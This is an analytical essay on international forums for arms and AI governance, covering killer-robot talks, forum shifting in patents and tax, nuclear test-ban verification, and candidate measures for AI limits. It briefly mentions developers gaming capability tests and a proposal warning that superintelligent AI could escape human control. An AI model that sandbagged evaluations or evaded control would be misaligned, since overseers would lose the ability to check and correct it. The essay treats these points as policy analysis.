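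Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, counted more than 95 countries in favour of a treaty, according to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding rules. China, Iran and Ukraine were among those that supported a new protocol or were open to one, while Britain, Japan, South Korea and Turkey preferred a non-binding agreement, according to Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, which summarises reporting by The Guardian. Antena 3 says France and Germany also preferred a non-binding agreement, but WGCU lists both among at least 50 countries that wanted a strict timetable for binding rules. Diplomats told The Guardian that Russia stalled deliberately, while the Americans looked for wording that everyone could accept. The American delegation said that President Trump and China's President Xi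 had discussed human control of autonomous weapons that week.

The talks ended on 21 November with an agreement to "develop" an instrument. The conference president, Julien Thöni, explained in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* that the parties chose this word because some delegations had refused to accept "negotiate". The experts will work on the instrument in 2027 and 2028, then recommend whether it should become a binding protocol.

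Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" because a binding treaty was still possible, but acknowledged that the Secretary-General had wanted one by the end of 2026. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) regretted a missed opportunity and urged states to find a way to deliver what 163 of them had just called for in New York. Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate". Beatrice Fihn, founder of the advocacy group Lex International, said the decision pushed "the can down the road for two more years", according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*.

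The campaigners' assessment seems closer to the truth. The experts will now draft the instrument itself and not just its elements, which is some progress. But they must still do so by consensus, and the mandate gives Russia and the United States no new reason to accept in 2028 what they refused in 2026.

### Whether leaving works

In March 2026 the chair of the expert talks, Robert in den Bosch, told Reuters that some countries might pursue a breakaway treaty if the conference failed to agree (Le Poidevin). Campaigners say such a treaty would be quicker to agree, set a clear rule, and create a stigma that also affects countries that do not join.

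Supporters of leaving the CCW are right that a separate process can be faster. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch says governments can agree a treaty in 15 months, according to RBC-Ukraine. The Ottawa process took 14 months from Axworthy's invitation to the signing, and the Oslo process took 15 from its first meeting to an agreed text. The CCW has discussed autonomous weapons for more than twelve years without starting to negotiate. The comparison is a little unfair, since Ottawa and Oslo began with governments that already agreed on the aim and could draw on years of earlier discussion, but supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons now have both advantages too.

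The rules that came out of Ottawa and Oslo are also clearer. To tell whether a scattered mine is legal under the CCW's mine protocol, an inspector would have to know how a whole batch performs over 120 days, whereas the Ottawa treaty bans its members from laying that mine at all.

The evidence that stigma works is weaker. Stigma seems to have helped in peacetime, when countries outside the treaties had little need for the weapons, and to have failed when Russia and the United States thought mines and cluster munitions would be useful in Ukraine. It also did not keep all the members from leaving the treaties.

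The argument for staying is that the countries with the weapons take part in the forum. In August 2026, the UN and the ICRC said the November conference offered "the clearest path available" to binding rules, according to ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*. The history of landmines gives this argument some support. The United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and South Korea all joined the CCW's amended mine protocol but not the ban, so without the protocol, no treaty dedicated to mines would bind them. But the protocol's requirements are so weak that a party can lay mines on a vast scale without necessarily breaking it. On autonomous weapons, the same countries have used their participation to remove provisions and delay negotiations.

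Moving negotiations to the General Assembly removes the consensus rule while keeping the objecting states in the forum. Governments completed the Arms Trade Treaty this way in 2013, after Iran, North Korea and Syria had blocked it at a consensus conference. Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025) reports that 96 countries attended the Assembly's consultations on autonomous weapons in May 2025. A majority in the Assembly could adopt a treaty over American and Russian objections but could not make either country ratify it.

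Governments can also get both a weak protocol by consensus and a ban outside the consensus forum, though the order seems to matter. With landmines, the weak protocol came first and the ban followed 19 months later, so producers that rejected the ban were still subject to the protocol. With cluster munitions, the ban came first and its supporters then blocked the weak protocol. These are only two cases, but they suggest getting whatever agreement is possible in the consensus forum before leaving it. For autonomous weapons, that would mean waiting until 2028 and leaving promptly if the experts fail to agree. The drawback of waiting is that armies are becoming more dependent on autonomous weapons every year, and the ban on blinding lasers succeeded before armies depended on those lasers.

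### What carries over to AI thresholds

A breakaway treaty on frontier AI would cover much less of the relevant activity than the landmine ban does. Dozens of countries had used or made mines, so every new member meant fewer mines in the ground, even with the largest producers outside. Frontier development is concentrated in a few countries, so a treaty among the rest would cover almost none of it. If those other countries threatened to leave a consensus forum, the United States and China would not worry much unless the countries leaving could also restrict access to their own markets. Neither the Ottawa nor the Oslo treaty includes trade sanctions against non-members.

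Stigma would probably also be weaker for AI than it was for mines. People could see what mines did to civilians, and armies could often replace mines with other weapons. A frontier model has many legitimate uses, and the public would struggle to tell when it had crossed a threshold in biology or hacking. If a company kept the model for internal use, outsiders might never learn what it could do.

The biggest difference is that the landmine ban did not need a threshold. Its drafters had to define a mine, but not set a level above which mines were banned. The Oslo convention on cluster munitions did need some numbers. It exempts weapons with fewer than ten submunitions if each submunition weighs more than 4 kilograms, can detect and engage a single target, and has electronic self-destruct and self-deactivation mechanisms. This let Germany keep its SMArt 155 artillery shell. But anyone can count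 and weigh submunitions, and the results will not change over time. Test results for an AI model may depend on the testers' methods and the tools they give the model, and the developer can improve the model after the tests.

Autonomous weapons are a closer parallel. The ICRC wants to ban only the most unacceptable ones, such as those with unpredictable effects, so somebody has to decide how predictable a weapon's effects must be. The September 2026 text dropped predictability, reliability and traceability, which are the sort of properties that inspectors would need to test. This is only one text, and governments could restore them by 2028. But the omission suggests a risk that parties negotiating capability thresholds in a consensus forum will agree that humans should stay in control while removing the measurements that would show whether they do.

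## How states and firms move an issue from one forum to another

Canada and Norway each moved negotiations on a weapon out of a forum where states that defended the weapon had a veto, and started talks without those states. Governments and companies can also get a decision from a friendlier forum by choosing among existing forums, creating a rival, blocking a forum from acting, or redescribing an issue so that it falls under a different forum's mandate.

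### The moves

The easiest way to move an issue is to choose among existing forums. A government that belongs to both the World Trade Organization (WTO) and a regional trade agreement can often bring the same complaint under either. Busch (2007), in *Overlapping Institutions, Forum Shopping, and Dispute Settlement in International Trade*, argues that such a government considers future cases as well as its chance of winning. A WTO ruling sets a precedent for all its trade relations, while a regional ruling sets one only for trade with the agreement's other members. A government that has trade barriers like the one it is challenging may prefer the regional precedent, because other countries could use the broader one against it. For similar reasons, a country that hosts frontier AI developers could accept a capability threshold in a deal with one rival that it would oppose in a general treaty.

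States and firms engage in forum shopping when they seek a favourable decision on one problem. *The Politics of International Regime Complexity* (Alter and Meunier, 2009) distinguishes this from regime shifting, which aims to change the wider system of rules. The legal scholar Laurence Helfer developed the term "regime shifting" to describe what developing countries did after losing an argument over patents. Alter and Meunier also describe strategic inconsistency, in which a government obtains a contradictory rule in a second forum so that it can later choose which rule to follow.

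Creating a new body is harder than using an existing one, but its founders can choose the members and the voting rules. Morse and Keohane (2014), in *Contested multilateralism*, call this competitive regime creation. Their examples include the Global Fund and the vaccine alliance Gavi, which donor governments and foundations used to challenge the World Health Organization's authority over health. China's new AI organisation is a recent case. A rival forum can also be larger than the original. Russia never joined the Council of Europe's cybercrime convention and instead promoted a UN treaty, which the General Assembly adopted in 2024.

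Governments usually try the easier moves first. The political scientists Joseph Jupille, Walter Mattli and Duncan Snidal write that governments can use the existing institution, select another, change one, or create a new one. They argue that leaders do not compare every possible design, which helps explain why established institutions survive even major changes in circumstances.

Blocking a proposal in one forum can weaken it without ending it. In 2018 Canada and France proposed an international panel on AI. The United States vetoed it at the G7 in 2019, and Cihon and colleagues report that the negotiations then moved to the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries. They led to the Global Partnership on AI, which began in 2020 with the United States among its 15 founders. Roberts, Hine and colleagues found in *Global AI governance* (2024) that the partnership had made little progress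 towards agreeing meaningful rules.

Describing an issue as a different kind of problem changes which forum seems natural for it. According to Alter and Meunier, European governments set up separate talks on migration, where they could treat people fleeing persecution as economic migrants and so avoid their duties under refugee law. An AI model that can help design a pathogen could similarly be described as a weapon, an unsafe product or a public health problem, and each description suggests a different forum.

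The same moves occur within countries. The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones showed how opponents of nuclear power got around the small group of officials and members of Congress who had promoted it. The opponents took their case to other congressional committees, the courts and state regulators, and presented nuclear power as a safety problem instead of a source of cheap energy. AI companies that want federal law to pre-empt state law are trying to do the reverse, by moving the issue from many forums to one.

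### What makes a move succeed

Morse and Keohane say that a dissatisfied group needs an outside option, and others must believe the group will use it. If both conditions hold and nobody can veto reform, the existing institution should adapt and the group does not need to leave. An actual departure therefore suggests that others did not believe the threat or that someone blocked the reform.

Morse and Keohane illustrate the first possibility with UN sanctions. The Security Council ordered states to freeze the assets of people it associated with al-Qaida, and offered those people very little due process. A Saudi national, Yassin Kadi, sued in the European courts, which could not overrule the Council but could annul the regulation that applied its sanctions in the 27 countries of the European Union. The Council made only minor changes until the EU's highest court annulled the regulation in 2008.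 The Council then appointed an ombudsperson to review cases. Removing a name from the list had required consensus, but from 2011 the committee needed consensus to keep a name that the ombudsperson recommended removing. By 2013 this process had led to 26 removals and 3 refusals. Morse and Keohane infer that the Council had not taken the threat of an adverse judgment seriously enough.

An outside option can also be a source of power because using it can make others worse off. In the earlier worked example, government A accepted a rule of 5 that left it worse off than before the talks began, only because the others would have penalised it for staying out. The political scientist Lloyd Gruber calls this "go-it-alone power" because some states can proceed without the others and so deprive them of the old status quo. Erik Voeten applied similar reasoning to the Security Council, whose members may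 authorise an American military action they dislike if the United States could act without them.

Control of a large market or an essential technology makes such threats possible, but scholars disagree about whether it is enough. Daniel Drezner explains a country's bargaining power mainly by the size of its market. Sell (2010), in *The rise and rule of a trade-based strategy*, objects that the United States had a huge market throughout the 1970s and 1980s and still failed twice to strengthen international rules on intellectual property. It succeeded after Congress passed laws that let officials threaten specific countries with trade sanctions. Sell's argument is persuasive, since market size cannot explain a change that happened while the market stayed large. It also means a government with a large market for AI would need the legal power to exclude models before its market gave it much influence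 over a threshold.

A state or firm that moves an issue also needs allies in the new forum. *Contested multilateralism as credible signaling* argues that even a challenge that uses up resources and achieves little at first can help dissatisfied states later, because it shows how determined they are and can lead the two institutions to accommodate each other.

### Intellectual property

In the 1970s and early 1980s, governments negotiated patent rules at the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a UN agency in which each country has one vote. American companies wanted stronger protection abroad, while developing countries wanted weaker obligations for themselves, including more freedom to license production of patented drugs without the owner's consent. The talks had failed by 1985.

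American officials and companies had meanwhile started to treat intellectual property as a trade issue. Sell points out that the fit was not obvious, since trade agreements usually remove restrictions on competition and patents create them. The first attempt, a proposed code against counterfeit goods, failed because it came too late in the trade round that ended in 1979 and had too little support. In 1984 Congress let the US Trade Representative act against countries with inadequate intellectual property protection, even if they had broken no international rule. It also made protection a condition of certain tariff preferences.

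The United States still needed allies. In 1986 the Trade Representative, Clayton Yeutter, told the heads of Pfizer and IBM that the governments of Europe, Japan and Canada were under no pressure from their own industries to support an agreement. The two executives helped form a committee of about a dozen American companies to create that pressure abroad. Sell's earlier book, *Private Power, Public Law* (2003), treats this committee as central to what followed. American film, music and book publishers also needed persuading, because they preferred to threaten countries one at a time. They agreed to support multilateral talks only if the United States kept its power to make such threats.

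Brazil and India insisted from 1986 to 1989 that intellectual property belonged in WIPO. They assumed that existing arrangements would continue if the trade talks produced nothing. But in 1988 Congress required the Trade Representative to name the worst offenders each year and investigate them on a fixed timetable. The United States targeted Brazil, India and Thailand while negotiations continued. The alternative to an agreement was now American sanctions, and important developing countries accepted a deal partly because they hoped common rules would end this pressure.

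According to Morse and Keohane, developing countries had also expected the talks to cover mainly counterfeit goods, and then feared exclusion from the new trade system if they refused the wider agreement. The final 1994 Agreement on Trade-Related Aspects of Intellectual Property Rights (TRIPS) was almost identical to a draft that the trade secretariat had presented as "take it or leave it". It required every WTO member to meet minimum standards, including patents on medicines, and let other members enforce those standards through trade sanctions. Sell adds that some negotiators from developing countries did not fully understand what they were signing. Negotiators of an AI threshold could also lack that understanding, because so much of the expertise is inside the companies.

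The new forum produced a rule that was stricter, covered more countries and was easier to enforce than anything WIPO had managed. The United States still kept up its bilateral pressure, seeking even stronger protection in separate deals.

Developing countries responded by raising the issue of patents in forums on health, biodiversity, plant genetic resources and human rights. Statements from the World Health Organization helped them argue at the WTO that patents should not prevent access to medicines. In 2001 the WTO's members declared that governments could license the production of patented drugs to protect public health, and in 2003 they let countries export such drugs to countries that could not make their own. Alter and Meunier judge that these efforts did not fundamentally relax TRIPS but secured more flexibility than American and European companies wanted. The biodiversity campaign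 took longer, leading in 2024 to a WIPO treaty that requires patent applicants to disclose the origin of genetic resources they have used.

### Corporate tax

The OECD has led the writing of international tax rules for about sixty years, although most countries are not members. In 2021, more than 130 countries and territories in a wider forum run by the OECD agreed to a 15% minimum tax on multinational groups with annual revenue of at least €750 million. If such a group earns €100 million in a country that taxes it at 9%, its home country can collect the missing €6 million (ignoring an allowance for staff and buildings). If the home country does not, other countries where the group operates can. A low-tax country therefore gains little by staying out of the agreement.

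The choice of forum influenced both the revenue threshold and the tax rate. The threshold came from an earlier OECD rule on which groups must report their profits country by country. The rate reflected the need for consensus. The United States had suggested 21%, and by July 2021 the draft called for "at least 15%". Ireland, whose rate was 12.5%, refused to sign until the words "at least" were removed.

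African governments wanted a forum in which they had an equal say from the start. In November 2023 Nigeria introduced a resolution on their behalf in the General Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic issues, to begin work on a UN tax convention. Britain proposed an amendment changing the planned "framework convention" to a "framework", which need not be binding. The committee rejected the amendment and approved the resolution. A year later it approved terms of reference for the negotiations.

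| Second Committee vote | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| British amendment, 2023 | 55 | 107 | 16 |
| Whole resolution, 2023 | 125 | 48 | 9 |
| First disputed paragraph, 2024 | 119 | 48 | 5 |
| Second disputed paragraph, 2024 | 121 | 47 | 5 |
| Whole resolution, 2024 | 125 | 9 | 46 |

The figures come from the United Nations' *Second Committee Approves Nine Draft Resolutions, Including Texts on International Tax Cooperation* (2023) and *Concluding Its Session, Second Committee Approves 4 Resolutions, 2 Decisions* (2024). Votes against the whole text fell from 48 to 9, but opposition weakened less than that suggests. Almost as many countries as before opposed the two disputed paragraphs, so most former opponents seem to have abstained on the whole text as a milder protest. Argentina, Australia, Britain, Canada, Israel, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea and the United States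 still voted no.

Much of the tax debate was about the forum itself. South Africa's delegate complained of a "monopoly" held by clubs of rich countries. The United States said that the UN would duplicate and undermine existing talks. Switzerland argued that a simple majority could adopt rules that many countries would not apply, and the EU objected in 2024 that the text did not mention consensus. In the 1980s, Brazil and India had defended the established forum for patents, while the United States had wanted to leave it. On tax, developing countries wanted to leave the established forum and the United States defended it. Both times, the developing countries preferred a UN forum with equal votes, and the United States preferred one where its economic weight counted for more.

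The United States has since weakened the OECD agreement and left the UN talks. In January 2025 President Trump declared the agreement had no force in the United States, and in February the American delegation walked out of the UN negotiations. Congress then considered extra taxes on investors from countries whose taxes it regarded as unfair. In June the other G7 members agreed to exempt American groups from the two rules that let foreign countries collect extra tax on profits taxed below the minimum rate elsewhere, and Congress dropped the proposal. The OECD's wider forum accepted an exemption in January 2026. Much as with TRIPS, the United States threatened unilateral measures, reached terms with a few rich countries and then got a much larger group to accept them.

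The UN negotiators are due to deliver a convention and two protocols in 2027. Switzerland's warning is serious because many large multinationals have their headquarters in countries that voted no or abstained. But a country can tax business done on its own territory without permission from a company's home government. Countries without AI developers have less leverage, because they can restrict the sale of a model at home but cannot stop a company from training it abroad.

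### Who gains from having many forums

The legal scholar Eyal Benvenisti and the political scientist George Downs argued in 2007 that powerful states benefit from fragmented international law and help keep it fragmented. These states prefer many narrow agreements, which make it hard for weaker states to trade support across issues. They avoid creating strong independent courts and secretariats, and when a forum becomes too responsive to weaker states, they move to another or create a new one. Rich countries and large companies have a further advantage because they can afford experts in every forum. Cihon and colleagues, drawing on John Braithwaite and Peter Drahos's history of business regulation, note that the United States led most of the successful shifts between forums.

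Alter and Meunier's collection of case studies is less one-sided. Developing countries won some flexibility on medicines, and Kadi, who had no powerful state behind him, helped change how the Security Council works. A UN tax treaty would be a larger gain, but governments have not finished it. So far, powerful states have used forum shifting to establish rules, while weaker states and individuals have mostly used it to obtain exceptions and safeguards. These can matter a great deal, especially to people who need medicines, but they do not show that power is equal.

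Weaker governments also sometimes misuse their choices. Alter and Meunier describe governments that invited friendly election monitors and quoted whichever report was most favourable. AI developers could do the same if they could choose among several bodies able to certify that a model was below a threshold.

A lack of real alternatives limits all these strategies. According to Alter and Meunier, Christina Davis, who studies trade politics, thinks opportunities to choose a forum may be rarer than scholars imagine. Her *Overlapping Institutions in Trade Policy* (2009) finds that because the WTO limits coercion elsewhere, the hardest disputes go to the WTO, while governments settle easier ones bilaterally. A strong central forum can therefore restrict forum shopping even when other forums exist.

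### Whether AI needs a central forum

Cihon and colleagues asked in 2020 whether AI should have a central institution. They pointed out that the WTO is so influential that negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of breaching its rules. Without a central authority, treaties can contradict each other. For example, the Montreal Protocol encouraged companies to replace ozone-depleting substances with hydrofluorocarbons, which are potent greenhouse gases, and governments took decades to correct this. Centralisation also helps poorer countries and campaign groups that cannot afford to attend talks in many places.

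A central institution can take years to create and may adapt slowly. It also gives lobbyists a single target, although Cihon and colleagues acknowledge that powerful interests can dominate a fragmented system too. A public failure may make governments lose confidence in later, better proposals, while an institution that survives but achieves little may stand in the way of alternatives.

They thought forum shopping could rescue AI rules from deadlock or delay and weaken them. They also noticed that leading AI companies had joined the OECD's expert group but did not seem to give UN meetings the same priority. A forum that the companies ignore may lack the technical information to set a capability threshold.

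Cihon and colleagues thought a well-designed central body could be beneficial, but a badly designed one might be worse than fragmentation. They did not choose between the two models and, in the meantime, recommended monitoring whether AI institutions contradicted each other, whether they coordinated, and whether they filled gaps without central direction.

The number of AI governance initiatives has grown, and Tallberg and colleagues report that in 2020 international organisations overtook national authorities as the main source of new ones. But there is still no hierarchy among the bodies involved, and coordination is limited. Roberts and colleagues describe a "weak regime complex" in which some bodies build on each other's work, as the G7 did with the OECD's, but most work separately. This harms efforts that would benefit from common principles, though not those with little in common, such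 as work on autonomous weapons and on technical standards for businesses. The principles that governments do share tend to be vague and poorly implemented. All 193 members of UNESCO, the UN's education and science agency, adopted its recommendation on AI ethics in 2021, but by March 2023 fewer than a quarter had worked with UNESCO on the proposed policy tools.

Membership in AI initiatives overlaps heavily among rich countries and hardly at all elsewhere. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (Chesterman, 2026) cites a 2024 UN estimate for which Chesterman was the principal researcher. It found that only the G7 countries belonged to all seven leading AI initiatives, and that about a hundred countries belonged to none. The G7 governments can therefore choose among these seven forums, an option the countries outside all of them lack.

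It is less clear how much companies exploit the gaps. United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage* (2026) warns that developers may move to countries with laxer rules, but does not name any that have.

Roberts and colleagues favour strengthening existing institutions and the links between them, partly because rivalry between the United States and China makes an ambitious new body unlikely. They also note that an agreement between China, the EU and the United States might be enough to reduce the main risks, since so few places can develop and regulate advanced AI. Chesterman doubts that institutional design is the main difficulty. States can still control markets, infrastructure and companies, but a few companies decide what to build, how quickly and with what safeguards, and states and companies do not necessarily have an incentive to work towards a common end. If he is right,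 a central AI body would need the power to obtain information from those companies and members willing to act on it.

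## How the choice of measure limits which forum can set the limit

Any forum can announce a limit on AI, even without information from the companies, but its members have little reason to believe that others are keeping to the limit if they cannot tell when a developer has crossed it. This suggests that a forum can only set a limit its members can observe, and that a dispute over what to measure is therefore also a dispute over who decides. Nuclear testing is a good check on this idea because governments tried to limit it in three forums and drew the line in a different place each time.

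### Nuclear tests

Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union began talks in Geneva in October 1958 on ending all nuclear tests. They could detect explosions in the atmosphere from outside each other's territory, partly from the radioactive debris. A small underground explosion was harder to identify because it could look like an earthquake on a seismometer, so the Americans and British wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. The Soviet Union regarded such visits as spying. In March 1962 the subject moved to a committee of 18 countries, which could not agree on inspections either. By early 1963 the Soviet Union would allow two or three inspections a year, and the United States wanted at least seven.

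That July the three powers met on their own in Moscow and agreed a treaty in ten days by leaving out underground tests. The Partial Test Ban Treaty bans nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. It has no inspections, because each of the three could detect the others' tests in these places with its own equipment. It took effect in October 1963, and more than 120 countries eventually joined. France and China did not, and tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively. The Americans and Soviets moved their tests underground, where about three-quarters of the world's roughly 2,000 nuclear tests have taken place. The treaty greatly reduced fallout but did little to slow the development of weapons.

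In July 1974 President Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed a treaty limiting underground tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the Hiroshima bomb. They had agreed on a number before they agreed on how to measure it. Seismologists estimate the size of an explosion from the magnitude m of its seismic waves, using a formula of this form, where Y is the yield in kilotons:

m = a + b log₁₀ Y

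The constants depend on the rock. Seismologists have used a = 3.92 and b = 0.81 for hard rock at the American site in Nevada, and 4.45 and 0.75 for the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan. A Soviet test at the 150-kiloton limit would therefore register a magnitude of about 6.08. Applying the Nevada formula to that reading would give about 470 kilotons, about three times the limit. In the 1980s the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of likely violations, while many seismologists thought it was complying.

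Both governments had said they would respect the limit, but neither had ratified the treaty. In 1988 each let the other's scientists measure an explosion at its test site using a cable, placed in a nearby hole, that the shock wave crushed as it spread. A new protocol signed in June 1990 gave each side the right to take such measurements when the other planned a test above 50 kilotons, and to inspect the site of any test above 35. The US Senate approved the treaty by 98 votes to 0, and it took effect on 11 December 1990, seven weeks after the Soviet Union's last test.

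Negotiations on a ban on all nuclear explosions began in January 1994 at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which works by consensus. Monitoring was less of an obstacle by then, because experts attached to the conference had spent years running trial exchanges of seismic data. The draft treaty provided for 337 monitoring stations and laboratories around the world. India blocked the text in August 1996, objecting that the nuclear powers would not accept a deadline for disarmament and that the treaty could not take effect until India had ratified it. Australia then took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it on 10 September by 158 votes to 3 (Bhutan, India and Libya), with 5 abstentions.

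The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is still not in force because it requires ratification by all 44 countries listed in an annex. These countries had nuclear reactors and took part in the Conference on Disarmament's work in 1996. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel signed without ratifying, and the US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999 by 51 votes to 48. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, which brought the number of missing ratifications to nine. Most of the treaty's monitoring network operates anyway, and it detected all six North Korean nuclear tests, but members cannot demand an on-site inspection until the treaty takes effect.

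A forum can therefore set a limit that its members cannot fully observe. Two governments did so in 1974 without agreed verification and broadly kept to the limit for sixteen years, although they could not settle accusations of cheating. The ability to observe tests was also not enough to bring the 1996 treaty into force, because India's objections were not about seismology. But the limits of observation did determine what the 1963 treaty covered, and agreement on measurement made it possible to ratify the 1974 limit in 1990. Forums can also improve their members' ability to observe, as the experts in Geneva did, if governments give them enough time.

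### Four measures of AI

A nuclear explosion shakes the ground in other countries, but training an AI model has no comparable effect abroad. The table compares four possible measures for a limit on AI.

| Measure | Who can measure it | How a developer could game it | How fast it dates | Whether outsiders can check it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | The developer and the owner of the data centre | Leave some stages of training out of the count, or divide one run into several | Within a year or two, as algorithms improve | Roughly, from chips and electricity |
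| Tests of dangerous capabilities | Anyone with enough access to the model | Prepare the model for the test, or test it half-heartedly | Within a few years, as models reach the top score | Yes, if the developer gives access before release |
| Speed-up of AI research | The developer, and evaluators with access to internal records | Choose a flattering baseline, or leave out unreleased models | Estimates date within months | Only from inside the company |
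| Perplexity | Anyone with the model and the test text | Train on similar text, or improve the model in ways the score misses | The score keeps its definition, but the same score can later mean greater ability | Not from published figures alone |

### Training compute

Most treaty proposals start from compute because governments can track chips. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals whose limits differ by a factor of ten thousand. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil propose 10²¹ operations, which roughly 5 A100 chips could perform in a week. Tolga Bilge proposes 10²³ (roughly 530 chips), Robert Trager and colleagues 10²⁴ (5,300), and the campaign group PauseAI 10²⁵ (53,000).

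Inspectors could find a building with 53,000 chips from its purchases and electricity use, but five chips fit in a single server. A lower limit requires more intrusive inspections, much as smaller underground explosions did, so fewer governments are likely to accept it. The proposals also differ in what they would require above the limit. Bilge would allow only a joint international laboratory to go above 10²³, and nobody to go above 2.5 × 10²⁵. Scholefield and her co-authors would use compute only to select models for scrutiny. A network of government AI safety institutes would then audit each selected model, along with the developer's security and management, and could pause development if the risk was unacceptable.

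Recent evidence has weakened the case for using compute as the measure. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year were trained with less than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. He attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, a Chinese news report. Since June Anthropic has recommended a regulatory threshold of 10²⁵ operations, which McCandlish expects to affect Anthropic more than most other developers.

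On LessWrong, backslashN (*backslashN's Shortform*, 2026) called this bad news for international agreements that rely on verifying compute, because clusters too small for anyone to monitor may soon be dangerous. Vladimir Nesov replied that McCandlish's statement covers most of the released models, but that the largest may have used more compute. A limit of 10²⁶ might therefore still catch the most capable model of the year but miss others close behind it.

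The parties to a treaty could lower its limit as algorithms improve. If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take 10²⁵ in about 25 months. Miotti and Wasil want the parties to meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the limit. Heim and Koessler suggest a review every couple of months, which would be too often for most treaty conferences.

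### Tests of dangerous capabilities

Capability tests come closer to measuring what people fear. In an example from the Frontier Model Forum, novices simulate the main steps of a biological attack, some with a model's help and some without. The difference between the two groups' success rates shows how much the model helps.

Test results are harder to use than a count of operations. Scholefield and colleagues cite Luca Righetti's point that a model that fails a test of dangerous knowledge is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes may not be dangerous, because answering questions about biology is much easier than making a weapon. Small changes to a test's wording can also change a model's score considerably, and nobody can list in advance every ability that might cause harm. The UK AI Security Institute has said that tests cannot certify a model as safe. The funder Open Philanthropy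 has gone further, judging that capability evaluations are not on track for the role that governments and companies expect them to play.

This uncertainty makes the burden of proof important. Righetti wants tests that can persuade policymakers that a model is dangerous, such as a randomised trial with non-experts. Miotti and Wasil want developers to show that their models are safe. In a consensus forum, this choice would largely determine the outcome, because a single dissenting government could keep a model in use if members had to agree that it was dangerous, or stop it if they had to agree that it was safe.

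Tests also become outdated as models improve. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020 and GPT-4 had reached 86.4% by 2023, according to Understanding AI. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model cannot legitimately score much above 93%. A treaty that set its threshold at 80% in 2020 would have covered the leading model within three years, whether or not it was dangerous. A forum that relies on tests therefore needs permanent technical staff to develop new ones, and it needs access to the models. A legislature can obtain that access more easily than a treaty body can.

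### The limit that OpenAI proposed

On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Greg Brockman, its president, proposed a limit on AI ability itself. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they argue that even perfectly aligned AI could escape human control if it were far beyond human understanding. They want limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people, and these limits could rise as safety techniques improve and people become more capable. They also want developers to show that they have sufficient safeguards before crossing each of a series of capability thresholds.

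Altman and Brockman present shared standards as a solution to a competitive problem. OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models in September to work on safety and security, and says the pause set it back against competitors whose standards it did not know. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that Altman called the limit a "high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) points out that the proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits and what role governments would have.

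For the measure, they recommend perplexity alongside other evaluations. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had made the case for it earlier in the month in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Perplexity describes a model after pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict text and before it learns to behave as an assistant. The model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. For a test text of N tokens, the log-perplexity is:

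L = −(1/N) Σ ln p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

In this formula, p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and the sum runs over all N tokens. Researchers also call L the pretraining loss. L would be 0 for a model that was always certain and always right. Perplexity is eᴸ.

GPT-3.5, which powered the original ChatGPT, scored about 0.99 on OpenAI's main test text, and GPT-4 scored about 0.91. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, 0.99 means the model typically gave the correct token a probability of about 37%. Pachocki reports that a model at about 0.76 started to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. He expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, where the typical probability would be about 50%, but does not know what they will be. That uncertainty is his best argument for using perplexity, because people can only test for abilities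 they have thought of, while a limit on perplexity also applies to abilities nobody has predicted.

Pachocki wants developers to agree on a first limit and not cross it until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a specific milestone, such as a successor to the current practice of reading a model's written reasoning. He worries that AI could produce a burst of advances in pretraining as early as 2027, faster than monitoring improves. He did not say what the first limit should be or when it should start, according to Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki*.

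He also lists four weaknesses. Developers use different test texts and training data, so their scores are hard to compare. Perplexity does not correspond to any task people care about. It misses improvements made after pretraining, including step-by-step reasoning. Finally, some of any text is unpredictable, which limits how low the score can go. Nobody knows that limit, so small improvements may come to represent large gains in ability.

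Log-perplexities are hard to compare partly because models divide text into different numbers of tokens. Suppose two models predict a text equally well, so that the sum in the formula, ignoring its sign, is 800 for both. If one model divides the text into 1,000 tokens, its log-perplexity is 0.8. If the other divides it into 800, its log-perplexity is 1.0. The first appears better only because it uses smaller tokens. Dividing the sum by the number of bytes in the text would remove this difference. The blogger thezvi reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, suggested such a measure.

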